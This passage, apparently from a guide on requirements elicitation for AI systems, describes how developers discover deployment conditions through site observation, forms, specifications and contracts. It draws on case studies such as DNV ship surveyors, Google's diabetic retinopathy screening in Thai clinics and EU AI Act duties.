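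*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) has models study experts' decisions and describe the knowledge behind them instead of asking the experts, on the grounds that people often can't explain their own reasoning. This could help with skills that leave a good record, such as choosing which X-rays to repeat, but it can't supply facts that the record leaves out. A file of repeated X-rays may show that most come from the night shift, but someone still has to find out that the main room was closed.

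## Observing the work on site

Interviews miss many facts because operators decide what is worth mentioning. Observers can see the work without relying on that choice. During a night shift, for example, someone wheels the portable X-ray machine past the observer, whether or not a radiographer would have mentioned it. The observer still has to notice the machine and write it down.

An engineer who spends a night at the invented hospital with the chest X-ray model might notice habits, such as a radiographer raising every bed to the same angle, and workarounds, such as shared logins. The engineer might also notice surroundings that could matter, such as a bed rail that shows at the edge of each picture. The work may also differ from the written procedure, which tells staff to check each picture before leaving the bedside. At 3 a.m., the radiographer X-rays six patients in a row and checks the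 pictures downstairs, when it is too late to retake a bad one.

### What ship surveyors said and what they did

Sporsem, Hatling and colleagues (2023), in *Knowns and Unknowns*, studied this kind of gap at DNV, a company that inspects ships and issues the certificates they need to operate in international waters. DNV was replacing the software that its roughly 1,000 surveyors use to plan inspections and record faults. The software was conventional, but its developers had the same problem as an AI developer because most of them had never seen the workplace they were building for.

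The developers held a three-day workshop with 50 of the surveyors, and every two or three months they watched over video calls as members of the same group tried the new software. But one developer had never been on a tanker and had no idea what one looked like. Developers filled gaps in the surveyors' accounts with their own logic.

The researchers interviewed six people from development and management and three surveyors. They then spent more than 80 hours with seven surveyors at work, which meant crawling through storage tanks, climbing crane towers and driving for hours to remote ports.

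In interviews, surveyors described their work in simplified, general terms. On board, the inspection kept stopping. A surveyor couldn't enter a tank until the crew had measured the gas in it, and some tests couldn't be done during refuelling. Surveyors used these breaks to note down faults, but the breaks were short and unpredictable, and recording anything in the application took many taps. The application also used names for parts of the ship that surveyors didn't always recognise, so they took photographs or wrote notes by hand instead. Testing the application over a video call from an office is unlikely to reveal this problem, because the test doesn't have the interruptions of a real inspection.

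DNV had also added a chat function, hoping to save surveyors' discussions of difficult problems for others to learn from. Surveyors used it for simple questions and telephoned colleagues about the hard ones. An AI developer who trained a model on the chat records would be training it on the easy cases, and nothing in the records would show that the hard ones were missing.

One surveyor reported spending half the time on board talking to people. An inspection usually begins with coffee on the bridge, where the surveyor and the captain plan the day around drawings and checklists, printed or on the surveyor's screen. Surveyors considered this an informal part of the job that developers didn't need to hear about, so the developers didn't know that a captain might also be reading what their software displayed.

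Watching surveyors was less useful for putting their skill into words. Within minutes of boarding one ship, a surveyor decided to check all the lights certified for explosive atmospheres, and then found numerous other faults. Asked why, the surveyor mentioned experience, clues picked up while boarding and a "gut feeling". The researchers could list clues that surveyors use, such as fresh paint, an untidy deck or a tense crew, but could not give a rule that someone else could follow.

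Sporsem and colleagues conclude that observation is worth the effort, but their comparison is somewhat unfair to interviews. The interviews mainly concerned the purpose of the new system and how the developers had gathered requirements, and the researchers interviewed fewer surveyors than they watched. An interviewer who had asked "What did you write on paper during your last inspection?" might have learned about the handwritten notes. The study also doesn't measure whether observation improved DNV's software, and DNV helped fund the research.

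### From a single visit to a long placement

A site visit is the quickest form of observation. In a few hours, an engineer can follow one input from its source to the person who will act on the model's output, looking at the lamps, cables and handwritten notes in between. The main weakness is that the host usually chooses the hour and the route, so the engineer may see the site when it is tidier and quieter than usual.

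In contextual inquiry, the observer sits with someone doing real work and also asks about it as it happens, as an apprentice would ask a master. Karen Holtzblatt and Hugh Beyer, who developed the method, also have observers say what they think is going on so that the worker can correct them. An observer at the invented hospital might say, "You're writing that down because the network is slow," and the radiographer might reply that the network is fine but the ward doctor wants a paper copy. In an interview, neither of them would have had the paper in front of them. Surveyors on the ships similarly used whatever was going on around them as the starting point for more detailed explanations.

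Shadowing means following one person for a whole shift, then other people on other shifts, while asking fewer questions. It covers the time between tasks, including handovers, phone calls and waiting, which a two-hour session built around a single task would miss. Most of what the researchers learned at DNV came from shadowing.

In an apprenticeship, the observer does some of the work under supervision. An engineer can't X-ray patients, but can push the portable machine round the wards and discover that its cable doesn't reach the bed by the window. Doing a job also shows the observer how hard it is, which skilled people tend to understate because they no longer find it hard.

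The longest form of on-site observation is placing one of the developer's engineers with the operator for weeks or months. Software companies often call this person a forward-deployed engineer. An engineer who knows the model and has access to it can test a suspicion the same day, and is more likely than a short-term visitor to be there when something rare happens. But people who stay long enough get used to a place and stop noticing what is odd about it. They may also fix problems on the spot without telling anyone, so that no one else at the developer learns about the site. Writing down everything surprising during the first two weeks helps with both problems, as does sending a second engineer later.

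### How physicists learned to measure sapphire

Collins's study of a sapphire measurement shows what working side by side can add to published instructions. Physicists at Moscow State University had measured the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire crystals. The higher a crystal's Q, the more slowly its vibrations die away. Builders of gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a high-Q material. The Russians reported values of up to 4 × 10⁸ at room temperature, but until the summer of 1999 nobody elsewhere had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷ in sapphire, and some Western scientists doubted the Russian figures.

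To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small crystal in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, makes it vibrate and uses a laser to record how quickly the vibration fades. Energy also escapes through the thread, the clamp that holds it and the remaining air. The losses add up:

1/Q(measured) = 1/Q(crystal) + 1/Q(other losses)

If the crystal's own Q is 4 × 10⁸ and the other losses alone would limit it to 5 × 10⁷, the experimenter measures about 4.4 × 10⁷. A poor suspension can therefore make an excellent crystal look ordinary, and the result doesn't show which detail of the suspension caused the loss.

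In the summer of 1998, physicists from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Chekhov, then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Chekhov came back for another week in 1999, and in June the group measured a Q of over 10⁸. By watching Chekhov work, they had learned to do several things differently:

| Glasgow's earlier practice | Chekhov's practice | Why it helped |
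|---|---|---|
| Tended to accept a value if several runs in a morning agreed | Kept making tiny changes for days | A repeated low value could still come from the suspension |
| Pumped out air for about 2.5 hours before each run | Took half the time, saving the best vacuum for the final measurement | The group could fit in more runs |
| Used a long suspension, as in a full-size detector | Made the suspension as short as possible | A short thread was less likely to match the crystal's frequency and drain its energy |
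| Used steel piano wire | Used fine Chinese silk thread | The leader of the Glasgow group thought softer thread made exact clamping less critical |
| Used a commercial laboratory grease | Used lard, or grease from the skin | Grease reduces friction between thread and crystal, but the right kind and amount took practice |

Chekhov would run a thread across the bridge of the nose or behind an ear. The Glasgow physicists found that this worked with some people's skin and not others', and began recording in their notebook whose grease they had used.

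The Russians had published some of these details. Their book mentions the importance of a fatty film, gives pork fat as an example, and contains a diagram of a crystal on a very short suspension. A reader could easily take the diagram for a simplified sketch. Readers couldn't learn from the book how much grease was enough, or how many days of small adjustments to expect. A developer may likewise read the decisive fact in an operator's manual without realising how much it matters.

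The visits were also less necessary than they look. Between visits, the Glasgow group spent three weeks testing a piece of sapphire that Chekhov had left behind, tried 20 suspension arrangements and got no higher than about 2 × 10⁷. Chekhov then checked the Moscow notebooks and found that this piece wasn't as good as he had told them, so some of the failure was due to the crystal. An Australian group also reported repeating the Russian result independently in July 1999, so it was possible to succeed without Chekhov's help.

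The visits did give the Glasgow physicists a reason to persist through months of failure. They had seen Chekhov correctly predict which changes would improve or worsen a reading, so they kept believing the Russian results. Such trust could help a developer too. Army officials who had spent a week with an Israeli Patriot crew might have been slower to dismiss its data as atypical.

Chekhov's visits to Glasgow also suggest that developers could have operators come to them. A radiographer who looks through the test pictures may tell them within minutes that no patient on the night shift lies that straight.

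### Google's eye-screening model in Thai clinics

Google had trained a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Thailand had about 4.5 million diabetes patients and 200 retinal specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, a process that could take up to 10 weeks. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the model was more than 90 percent accurate and could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes.

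Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) watched and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics where Google had introduced the system (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*). *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes regular visits over eight months. The researchers looked at how nurses already screened patients, what they expected of the model, and what happened once they were using it.

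Google had trained the model on high-quality pictures and designed it to reject poor ones to avoid wrong answers. In the clinics, nurses were screening dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. Some nurses left the ceiling lights on while taking pictures, according to Andrew Ng's letter *From Proof of Concept to Production*. MIT Technology Review reported that the model rejected more than a fifth of the images.

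Under the study's original rules, a patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. The effects of an ordinary lamp could therefore reach a long way:

ceiling light on → poor picture → rejected image → referral → a day off work for the patient

The connection also caused trouble, because the system had to upload each picture for processing. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours.

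Nurses worked around the system by retaking or editing rejected pictures. One who couldn't get a single clean picture of a retina took two partial ones and wanted a diagnosis from the pair, which Ng describes as an unexpected case. NZ Optics reports that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because those patients might have to spend time and money on an immediate referral. This could also distort the results. If patients who lived far from a hospital tended to stay out, the study would have tested the model on a different group from the one a national programme has to screen.

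A nurse could have answered a direct question about ceiling lights or upload times. Beede and colleagues combined observation with interviews, and their summary doesn't separate what each contributed, so the study can't show that observation was needed to find these conditions. It does show why someone needs to follow the whole process, because "Is the lighting adequate?" sounds like a minor question to anyone who doesn't know that a dark patch on a picture can send a patient to another town.

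The visits led eye specialists to begin, during the study, reviewing rejected images alongside patients' medical records, so a rejection no longer led automatically to a referral. Beede reports that this helped avoid unnecessary journeys, missed work and anxiety.

Two years later, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues published a trial of the system in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (2022). They screened patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020, so the trial seems to have overlapped with the clinic visits. It did not test what Google had learned from the fieldwork. Among 7,651 patients, the model detected 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 percent for the regional specialists who checked the same images. Both correctly cleared about 95 percent of patients without such disease.

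These good results don't contradict the fieldwork, because a model can be as accurate as a specialist while a slow connection keeps patients waiting for hours. The trial's summary groups rejected images with disease and poor eyesight as reasons for referral, which together applied to 31.5 percent of patients, and gives no separate figure for rejections. A 2026 review in Retinal Physician gives a range of 8 to 39 percent for images rejected in the trial. If that range reflects differences between sites, a developer who visited only the best site would have had little warning of conditions at the worst.

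Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, accept the accuracy figures but point out that the trial did not prove several supposed benefits, including better attendance at follow-up appointments. They add that some patients might have no specialist to see. Google kept the model in use and later reported more than 600,000 screenings worldwide in a post.

### Watching people use language models

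An observer can look at the room and equipment where a camera model is used, but much of what matters for a language model is in what people type and the facts they leave out. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes an experiment in which chatbots identified medical conditions with 95 percent accuracy in the lab. When volunteers described the same kinds of problem to the chatbots, accuracy fell below 35 percent because of how the volunteers put their questions, and they did worse than people using a Google search.

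The volunteers were working through scenarios, so the experiment doesn't show what sick people type at home. But it does suggest that an observer should record what the person knew but didn't tell the model, since a saved conversation leaves this out.

Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, are also harder to observe in use because the person using one may be elsewhere while it works. Suppose a clinic uses an agent to book appointments. The log shows 200 bookings a day and hardly any complaints. An observer at the front desk sees a receptionist spend half an hour every afternoon moving bookings that clash with the doctors' actual lunch breaks, which are listed on a sheet of paper taped to a drawer. The receptionist regards this as tidying up and has never reported it as an error.

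Observers should stay after an agent finishes to see what people do with its work. They should also watch how people respond when it requests approval. Someone who reads every request is a much better safeguard than someone who clicks "yes" while on the phone, but the log may look the same in both cases.

### Planning a visit and taking notes

Before the visit, the observer should read the written procedure and the developer's list of sensitivities. The first visit can be a trial run. Sporsem and colleagues used theirs to get a general idea of the surveyors' work before writing guides for the remaining observations and interviews.

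For each input that the model will receive, it helps to record:

- the time, the place, the equipment and any settings the observer can see
- who produced the input and what they were doing immediately before
- how many attempts it took, and what happened to the failed ones
- anything that people wrote on paper, said by telephone or entered later

Failed attempts are easy to overlook because the finished record usually contains only the successful one. If a radiographer in the invented hospital takes three pictures and deletes two, the archive makes the work look much better than it was, even though the model may receive all three. Similarly, Collins recommends that scientists publish how many runs a measurement took, because other people can't judge from the result alone how hard it was to get.

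Observers should usually wait for a pause before asking questions. Asking "Why did you do that?" during a task may change how the person does the rest of it, and during a medical procedure the interruption could be dangerous. For most questions, the observer can note the time and ask ten minutes later. If evidence is about to disappear, such as a handwritten list that someone is about to throw away, it makes sense to ask sooner, provided the interruption is safe.

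The choice of shifts matters as much as the notes. A developer with time for six visits will learn more from two nights, a weekend, a Monday morning, a holiday period and a day at another site than from six Tuesday visits. Some conditions depend on the season, such as low sun, wet coats or a winter flu outbreak, so at least one visit should be at a different time of year. If the schedule doesn't allow that, the developer should record in the notes which seasons were not observed.

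Observers also need to keep what they saw apart from what they think it means. Three columns are enough, as in these notes from the invented hospital:

| Seen or heard | Observer's reading | What the radiographer said later |
|---|---|---|
| 03:10. Deleted two of three pictures of one patient. | The machine takes bad pictures. | The patient kept coughing. |
| 03:25. Left the ward lights off. | Nobody thinks light matters for an X-ray. | Other patients were asleep. |
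| 03:40. Switched the machine off and on between wards. | The machine is faulty. | It saves the battery. |

All three readings were reasonable but wrong. If the observer had written only "machine faulty", the developer might have asked the maintenance department about a fault that didn't exist and never learned that the machine restarts several times a night.

The observer should write up the notes the same day and then show them to the people who did the work. Sporsem and colleagues presented their findings at a workshop with surveyors and DNV's managers, who mostly confirmed them. If the notes describe workarounds, a developer would do better to check them with the workers first, without their managers present.

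### What a visit can miss

People may behave differently because someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. The radiographer who normally checks pictures downstairs might check each one at the bedside while an engineer is present. Sporsem and colleagues acknowledge the risk in general. They had the impression that the surveyors spoke freely and enjoyed showing their work, but this doesn't rule out the effect.

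Being watched changes some conditions less than others. A nurse can take more care with the camera when a visitor is present, but can't speed up the internet connection or reduce the number of patients. Developers can therefore trust what they see of rooms, equipment and queues more than what they see of rule-following. Longer stays help because keeping up a performance on a busy shift is tiring. Developers can also check their observations against records from shifts that nobody watched.

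Rare conditions are a more stubborn problem. If something happens on a fraction p of shifts, and each shift is independent of the others, the chance of seeing it at least once in n shifts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a condition occurs on one shift in 20, three visits give the observer a 14 percent chance of seeing it. A 95 percent chance takes 59 visits, more than most developers could make. The observer can instead ask people to act out the rare event, though this works only for events that somebody thinks to mention. For example, if the observer asks a radiographer to show what they do when the network goes down, the radiographer will go to the cupboard where the paper forms are kept, and the observer can see what is on them.

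A site can also change after the visit. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* warns that patients and surroundings may change after launch, and that adding a model can prompt clinics to reorganise their work. A developer who observed a clinic before installing the system should go back once people have got used to it.

Managers' usual objection is cost. At DNV, a visit meant buying protective equipment and losing working time to travel, and the developers had repeatedly asked to go on a ship. Sporsem and colleagues reply that even a few days of watching produced insights that could have saved many hours of development. They didn't measure the savings, but these could plausibly outweigh the cost of a visit to a site where mistakes are expensive. The argument is weaker for a developer with hundreds of similar sites, who might visit a few that differ as much as possible and use interviews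 for the rest.

Some operators will refuse access, often for good reasons such as patients' privacy or security. Even a willing host may have to restrict what an observer does. The researchers at DNV, for example, couldn't take photographs on tankers because they had no explosion-proof camera. If an engineer can't enter a ward, the hospital may still be able to provide pictures of the empty room or have an employee follow a shift with the developer's list. An employee will miss some things an outsider would find strange, so the developer should ask for samples as well as descriptions.

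The last difficulty is that observers may not know what to look for. Critics of observation argue that its discoveries depend on luck. Sporsem and colleagues accept this when the aim is to identify particular requirements, but think luck matters less for understanding the setting and limits of someone's work. This only partly answers the criticism, because AI developers do need particular facts. An observer who doesn't know that a model is sensitive to small printed labels could see a hundred X-rays without noting that each one has a label in the corner.

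Sending two people helps, one who knows the model's weaknesses and one who doesn't and will therefore look at other things. If the hospital permits it, they should bring back samples even if nothing seems wrong with them, such as 50 consecutive pictures with the time and machine noted for each. If the developer discovers six months later that the model reacts to labels in the pictures, someone can check the samples for them.

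## Using forms, specifications and contracts to record conditions

A developer that serves 40 hospitals may be able to visit only a few of them, but it can send all 40 the same form with very little effort. A written record also remains when staff leave, so if the engineer who spent a night on the wards quits, a successor can still read that the main X-ray room closes at 1 a.m. The record can also include the name of the person who has to keep a fact up to date, which people rarely settle in conversation.

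Documents are much worse at bringing out facts nobody has mentioned. A form covers only what its author foresaw, and nobody is there to notice an odd answer and follow it up. The form also tends to go to a manager, who may know little about the night shift.

The answer "not applicable" makes this worse because it takes the operator a second to type, while a proper answer might take half an hour and lead to more questions. The developer can't tell whether the operator considered the question or just wanted to finish the form. MITRE advises resisting this answer, but a busy person can easily ignore that advice. Requiring a reason for each "not applicable" at least makes it slower to give than some real answers.

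### Who informs whom

Most documents about an AI system tell operators or other developers about the system, and few tell the developer about the place of use:

| Document | Who writes it | Who learns from it | What it can record about the place of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator questionnaire | The operator, answering the developer's questions | The developer | Whatever the questions cover |
| Operational design domain statement | Usually the developer | Operators and testers | The limits the system is meant for, even if a site falls outside them |
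| Model card | The developer | Anyone choosing or using the model | Intended uses and known weaknesses |
| Datasheet | Whoever collected a dataset | Developers who train or test on it | Where the data came from |
| Contract | Both sides | Both sides | Promises about equipment, data and notice of changes |

Operational design domain statements come from automated driving, where they describe the roads, weather and traffic a vehicle is designed to handle. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) cites interview research in which people building perception systems for cars could not specify requirements in advance and relied on these statements instead.

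For the invented chest X-ray model, a statement might limit use to adults who stand or sit in front of a fixed machine. Testers would then know which conditions to cover, and a hospital would know when not to trust the model. But the developer can write the statement without contacting any hospital, and a manager can sign it without checking what happens on the night shift. The developer would learn more by sending it to the hospital and asking how many of its last 100 chest X-rays fell outside these limits, and why. Ryan and McDermid's worry that written limits create false confidence seems most justified when nobody has counted these exceptions.

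In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets to record why and how a dataset was collected. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that give a model's intended uses and test results. In *Characterizing and Detecting Mismatch in Machine-Learning-Enabled Systems*, Lewis, Bellomo and Ozkaya (2021) wrote that such documents at the time left out what software engineers and operations staff need to know, were not machine-readable, and helped people choose or evaluate an existing model more than build a whole system around one.

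Publishing a card with a new model is now routine. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, shows the card on the model's page and lets developers add labels that software can read, which partly removes the second limit. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish much longer "system cards", which mostly report tests of what a model can do and how safe it is. Documentation inside projects is often less formal. Ferreira and colleagues cite a survey of 188 practitioners in which the main format for recording requirements was the notebook, a file that mixes code with comments.

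None of these documents has a space for a hospital to reply, but a developer can still use them to prompt comments from staff. If a datasheet states that every patient in the training pictures was standing, a radiographer reading it may point out that patients on the wards lie down. The developer can send the relevant page to night staff and ask them to cross out anything that wasn't true of their last shift.

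### Assumptions that project teams did not share

Lewis and colleagues, who work at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, studied problems that arose because someone had information and did not pass it on. Between November 2019 and July 2020 they interviewed 20 people with experience of building or deploying working machine-learning systems. They asked for examples of "mismatch", meaning a problem caused by a wrong assumption about part of a system, which people could have avoided by sharing information. They found 140 mismatches and traced them to 232 missing pieces of information:

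| What the missing information was about | Share of the 232 | Most common gap, with its share of the row |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 36% | Test cases and data, and specifications (17% each) |
| The operational environment, meaning the computers that run the model | 16% | Logs, user feedback and other data from use (54%) |
| The task and its purpose | 15% | Business goals (29%) |
| Raw data | 10% | How, when and where somebody collected it (48%) |
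| The development environment | 9% | Programming languages and tools (45%) |
| Operational data, which the model processes in use | 8% | Statistics to compare with the training data (37%) |
| Training data | 6% | How somebody prepared it from the raw data (62%) |

The trained model probably comes first because it is mainly what data scientists hand over to software engineers, and most of the interviewees were data scientists. "Operations" in this study means the staff who deploy and monitor the software, so a radiographer would not count. Only 24 percent of the gaps concerned the operational environment or operational data, but interviews with ward staff might have produced a higher figure. The study can't show what share of all failures comes from unshared facts, because the researchers excluded any problem that sharing information would not have solved.

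They then had 31 people, including 15 of the interviewees, rate how important it was to share each of 34 kinds of information. Most ratings fell between "important" and "very important", so they are little help in deciding what to cut from a form. Data from use, such as logs, received the most "not important" ratings, although interviewees had given 20 examples of problems caused by lacking it. One data scientist described being asked to investigate bad predictions that the team couldn't reproduce without the original inputs. Every respondent thought it important to share the format and meaning of operational data, but lacking that information caused the problem in only three examples.

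A developer who used these ratings to design a form might therefore drop a question about one of the most common gaps. Lewis and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the small number of operations staff in the survey. They had asked the interviewees to suggest operations staff, but most couldn't identify anyone in that role on their team.

As a remedy, the researchers planned a set of "descriptors", structured files that list the attributes of each part of a system so that a program can compare them. A rule might state, for example, that the memory a model needs must not exceed the memory on the server. For data, they suggested a chi-square test, which compares the inputs seen in use with those expected from the training data:

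χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² / Eᵢ

Here Oᵢ is the number of inputs of kind i seen in use, and Eᵢ is the number expected if use matched training. Suppose 5 percent of the training pictures for the invented X-ray model came from portable machines. In one week the hospital takes 400 pictures, 120 on its portable machine. The expected numbers are 20 portable and 380 fixed, so χ² is 100²/20 + 100²/380, or about 526. With two kinds of input, chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 less than 5 percent of the time.

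A large χ² value shows that the inputs differ, but not necessarily that the model performs worse. If 5.5 percent of 40,000 pictures came from portable machines, χ² would be about 21, well above the threshold, though the difference would hardly matter. The program can compare only what the files record, so if no descriptor has an entry for the machine that took each picture, or for the label printed in its corner, the test can't detect a change in either. When Lewis and colleagues published the study, they had not yet built the descriptors or tried them in industry.

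### Unwritten requirements in a Brazilian project

Better forms are of little use if a project doesn't record what it learns. Ferreira and colleagues examined work done from January 2025 to March 2026 on a model that sorts text by theme. Brazil's national participation platform had received more than 60,000 proposals from citizens, too many for government agencies to read and organise by hand.

The project had no specification, so the researchers reconstructed one from 43 items, including code, presentations and meeting notes. They arrived at 95 requirements and criteria. They counted one as formalised if an issue in the project's task tracker or a meeting note stated it explicitly, which is a low bar, and only 38 of the 95 (40 percent) met it:

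| Kind of requirement or criterion | Reconstructed | Formalised |
|---|---|---|
| What the system should do | 21 | 13 |
| Qualities such as speed, and other constraints | 12 | 6 |
| When to accept an output or delivery | 23 | 13 |
| How to assess the system | 22 | 6 |
| What would make the project worthwhile | 17 | 0 |

Interviews with six people involved in the project then added 14 requirements and 7 criteria that the researchers had not found in the documents.

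The team had developed the model on laboratory computers with graphics processors and learned late that the production servers had none, so the model had to run on ordinary processors. In another case, the product team expected three categories for each proposal, each with a score, but received one category with three scores. The data engineer also found that business rules unknown to both the engineers and the product team had been applied inconsistently to the data. People discovered these problems when they tried to connect the model to real data and equipment.

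The most important requirement was the list of categories, but nobody clearly had the authority to decide it. The list passed between the government body, the development team and the moderators, and when it seemed nearly finished, someone rejected it as not what they wanted. The team eventually adapted a standard government vocabulary. During an interview, the director of the government body looked at a table of results and asked whether each proposal could have only one tag, since almost every proposal involved several policies. The interviewer may have influenced this reaction, but it suggests that developers could attach a few sample outputs to a form and ask what is wrong with them, because people can often reject a bad result even when they couldn't have specified a good one.

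Ferreira and colleagues recommend adding a "requirement revealed" field to experiment reports, so that a team records each requirement when it comes up. The field would also be useful in site visit notes and support call records.

The 40 percent figure depends on how the researchers divided up the requirements, and they acknowledge that others might have divided them differently. The first author belonged to the development team, conducted the interviews and did most of the analysis. The researchers also had few documents from the government side, where someone may have written down more. The study does not show that a fuller specification would have produced a better classifier.

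### Duties under law and contract

The EU AI Act will require developers and operators of "high-risk" systems to record and exchange some information about deployment conditions. High-risk systems are broadly those used in sensitive areas, such as hiring and credit, or in regulated products, such as medical devices.

Three European Commission articles require developers to consider the setting in which a system will be used. Under *Article 10*, training and test data must take into account the system's intended "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting", as far as its intended purpose requires. Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data represent and identify relevant gaps. *Article 9*, on risk management, requires them to consider the training they can expect operators to have and the "presumable context" of use. *Article 13* requires the instructions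 for use to describe known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy, as well as the hardware and maintenance the system needs.

None of these articles requires the developer to ask the operator anything. A developer can assume a context, as Army officials did when they assumed that no crew would run a Patriot for very long. The Act's definition of "intended purpose", which Springlex's *Article 10 Data and data governance* reproduces, includes the specific conditions of use, but the developer specifies those conditions in its own documents. A developer that assumes patients stand up could write that assumption into the instructions and choose its data to match.

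The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires operators to follow the instructions and, if they control the input data, to make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative. They must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform the developer where relevant. If they have reason to think using the system as instructed creates a risk, they must report this without undue delay and stop using the system. They must report a serious incident immediately. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires developers to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. This data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources.

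This information reaches the developer only after the system is in use, so it can't replace questions asked beforehand. Operators also monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use". If the instructions don't mention patients lying down, a hospital may have no reason to track how many do.

As of December 2026, developers can't yet rely on most of these duties. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, partly because technical standards were late, as the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates:

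| Duty | Hiring, credit, education and other uses in Annex III | Medical devices, lifts and other products in Annex I |
|---|---|---|
| Developer considers the setting in its data and risk management, and writes instructions (Articles 9, 10 and 13) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Operator follows instructions, monitors and reports (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 72's duty to monitor systems after release appears to apply already, because the Act's general starting date, in *Article 113*, is 2 August 2026 and the postponement covers a different chapter. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so the article has little practical effect for now. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans. According to Legal 500, high-risk systems on the market before the relevant date generally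 come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though systems for public authorities have their own rule.

The invented X-ray model would probably count as a medical device, and duties would apply from August 2028. The parcel camera from the earlier example would probably not be high-risk, because the amending regulation does not treat quality control unrelated to safety as a safety function. If the developer wants the depots to report changes, it will have to require that in the contract.

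The contract could list the changes that the sensitivity tests showed to matter, such as moving the camera, replacing lamps or running the belt faster than 1 metre per second. A clause about "any material change" would not help much, since a depot supervisor can't judge what is material to a model. The contract should also avoid punishing disclosure. If the depot loses its right to support whenever the belt runs too fast, a supervisor who notices the problem has a good reason not to report it. The developer could promise to retest the model after any reported change and to continue support in the meantime.

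People also don't always stick to the contracts they sign. *The State-of-Practice in Requirements Elicitation* (Palomares, Franch and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2010 survey of 377 people at Chinese companies about what happened when requirements changed after the contract. Only 14 percent followed the contract, while 80 percent tried to negotiate. The survey is old and concerns ordinary software, but it suggests that a contract should name someone to call when conditions change.

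### Writing a form field

A field is more likely to bring out an unmentioned fact if it asks for four things:

- **A measured range.** The operator gives the lowest and highest values, or a count, over a recent period. The Patriot warning about "very long run times" shows what happens without a number.
- **How the operator knows.** A figure from a machine's records deserves more trust than one from memory, but the two look identical on a form unless someone asks.
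- **When it was last different.** Like an interview question about one incident, this directs people to a particular day.
- **Who would know better.** A manager who has never worked at night can name someone who does, without having to admit to guessing.

These are two entries for the invented hospital, both completed by the head of radiology:

| | Poor entry | Improved entry |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Describe any unusual patient positioning, or enter N/A. | How many chest X-rays did each machine take in the last seven days? How many patients were standing, sitting or lying down? |
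| Answer | N/A | Main room: 280, all standing. Portable machine: 120. I opened 30 of those, and 25 patients were lying down and 5 sitting. |
| How do you know? | (not asked) | The totals are from the image archive. For the main room, I assumed everyone stood. |
| When was it last different? | (not asked) | In March the main room closed for two weeks, and we used the portable machine for everyone. |
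| Who would know better? | (not asked) | The senior radiographer on nights. The emergency department has its own room, and I don't have its figures. |

The first answer is honest, but the developer learns nothing from it. The developer learns from the second that 30 percent of the pictures come from a portable machine, that this share can rise to 100 percent, and that there is another room to ask about. It also learns that the head of radiology only assumed that patients in the main room stand, so someone should check. The developer can add these facts to its condition register, the list of known conditions.

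The form should offer "I don't know" as a separate answer from "not applicable". Otherwise, people who lack the information may choose "not applicable", and the developer will think it has an answer. As with interviews, the developer should send different questions to different people.

This design follows from the known causes of omission, but the studies described here did not test it. It also makes forms longer. Covering 50 conditions this way takes 200 questions, and someone faced with that many will probably start guessing. The developer should use the full version only for the few conditions its tests have shown the model is sensitive to, and ask for a simple count or a sample for the rest.

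## Combining methods and deciding when to stop

A developer that has interviewed operators, visited a few sites and collected forms still has to judge how much it has missed. Much depends on which methods it used, because a fact that one method can't reach may be easy to get with another:

| | Interviews | Observation | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes of omission it reaches best | The fact seemed irrelevant, or people assumed the developer knew it | The fact is part of a habit, or is hard to put into words | The fact seemed irrelevant, and a field asks for a number |
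| Cost | An hour or two per operator, plus preparation and analysis | At least a shift per visit, plus travel and permission | Little for the developer, but possibly hours for the operator |
| What it misses | Topics that neither person thinks of, and details that never caused trouble | Rare and seasonal events, unwatched shifts, and people's reasons | Anything the author didn't foresee |
| Sign that it is failing | Answers are short and general, and nothing puzzles the interviewer | Everyone follows the written procedure, and the notes contain no surprises | Many answers are "not applicable", round numbers, or the same at every site |

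Information that people deliberately withhold doesn't fit neatly into any one column. An observer may see a shared login that nobody would admit to, and a frightened employee may tell a trusted interviewer about things they would never do in front of a visitor.

Developers often learn more by using two methods than by doing twice as much of one. *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process* (Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, 2024) gives the example of two analysts who each find 40 percent of the facts about a problem. Together they have 40 percent if they found the same facts, and 80 percent if their lists don't overlap.

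### Why experiments favour interviews and field researchers favour observation

Reviews of elicitation experiments seem to recommend putting most of the effort into interviews. Davis, Dieste and colleagues (2006) concluded in *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. Card sorting, ranking and thinking aloud tended to do worse, and the analyst's experience did not seem to matter. They called these findings preliminary because most of the studies had not been replicated.

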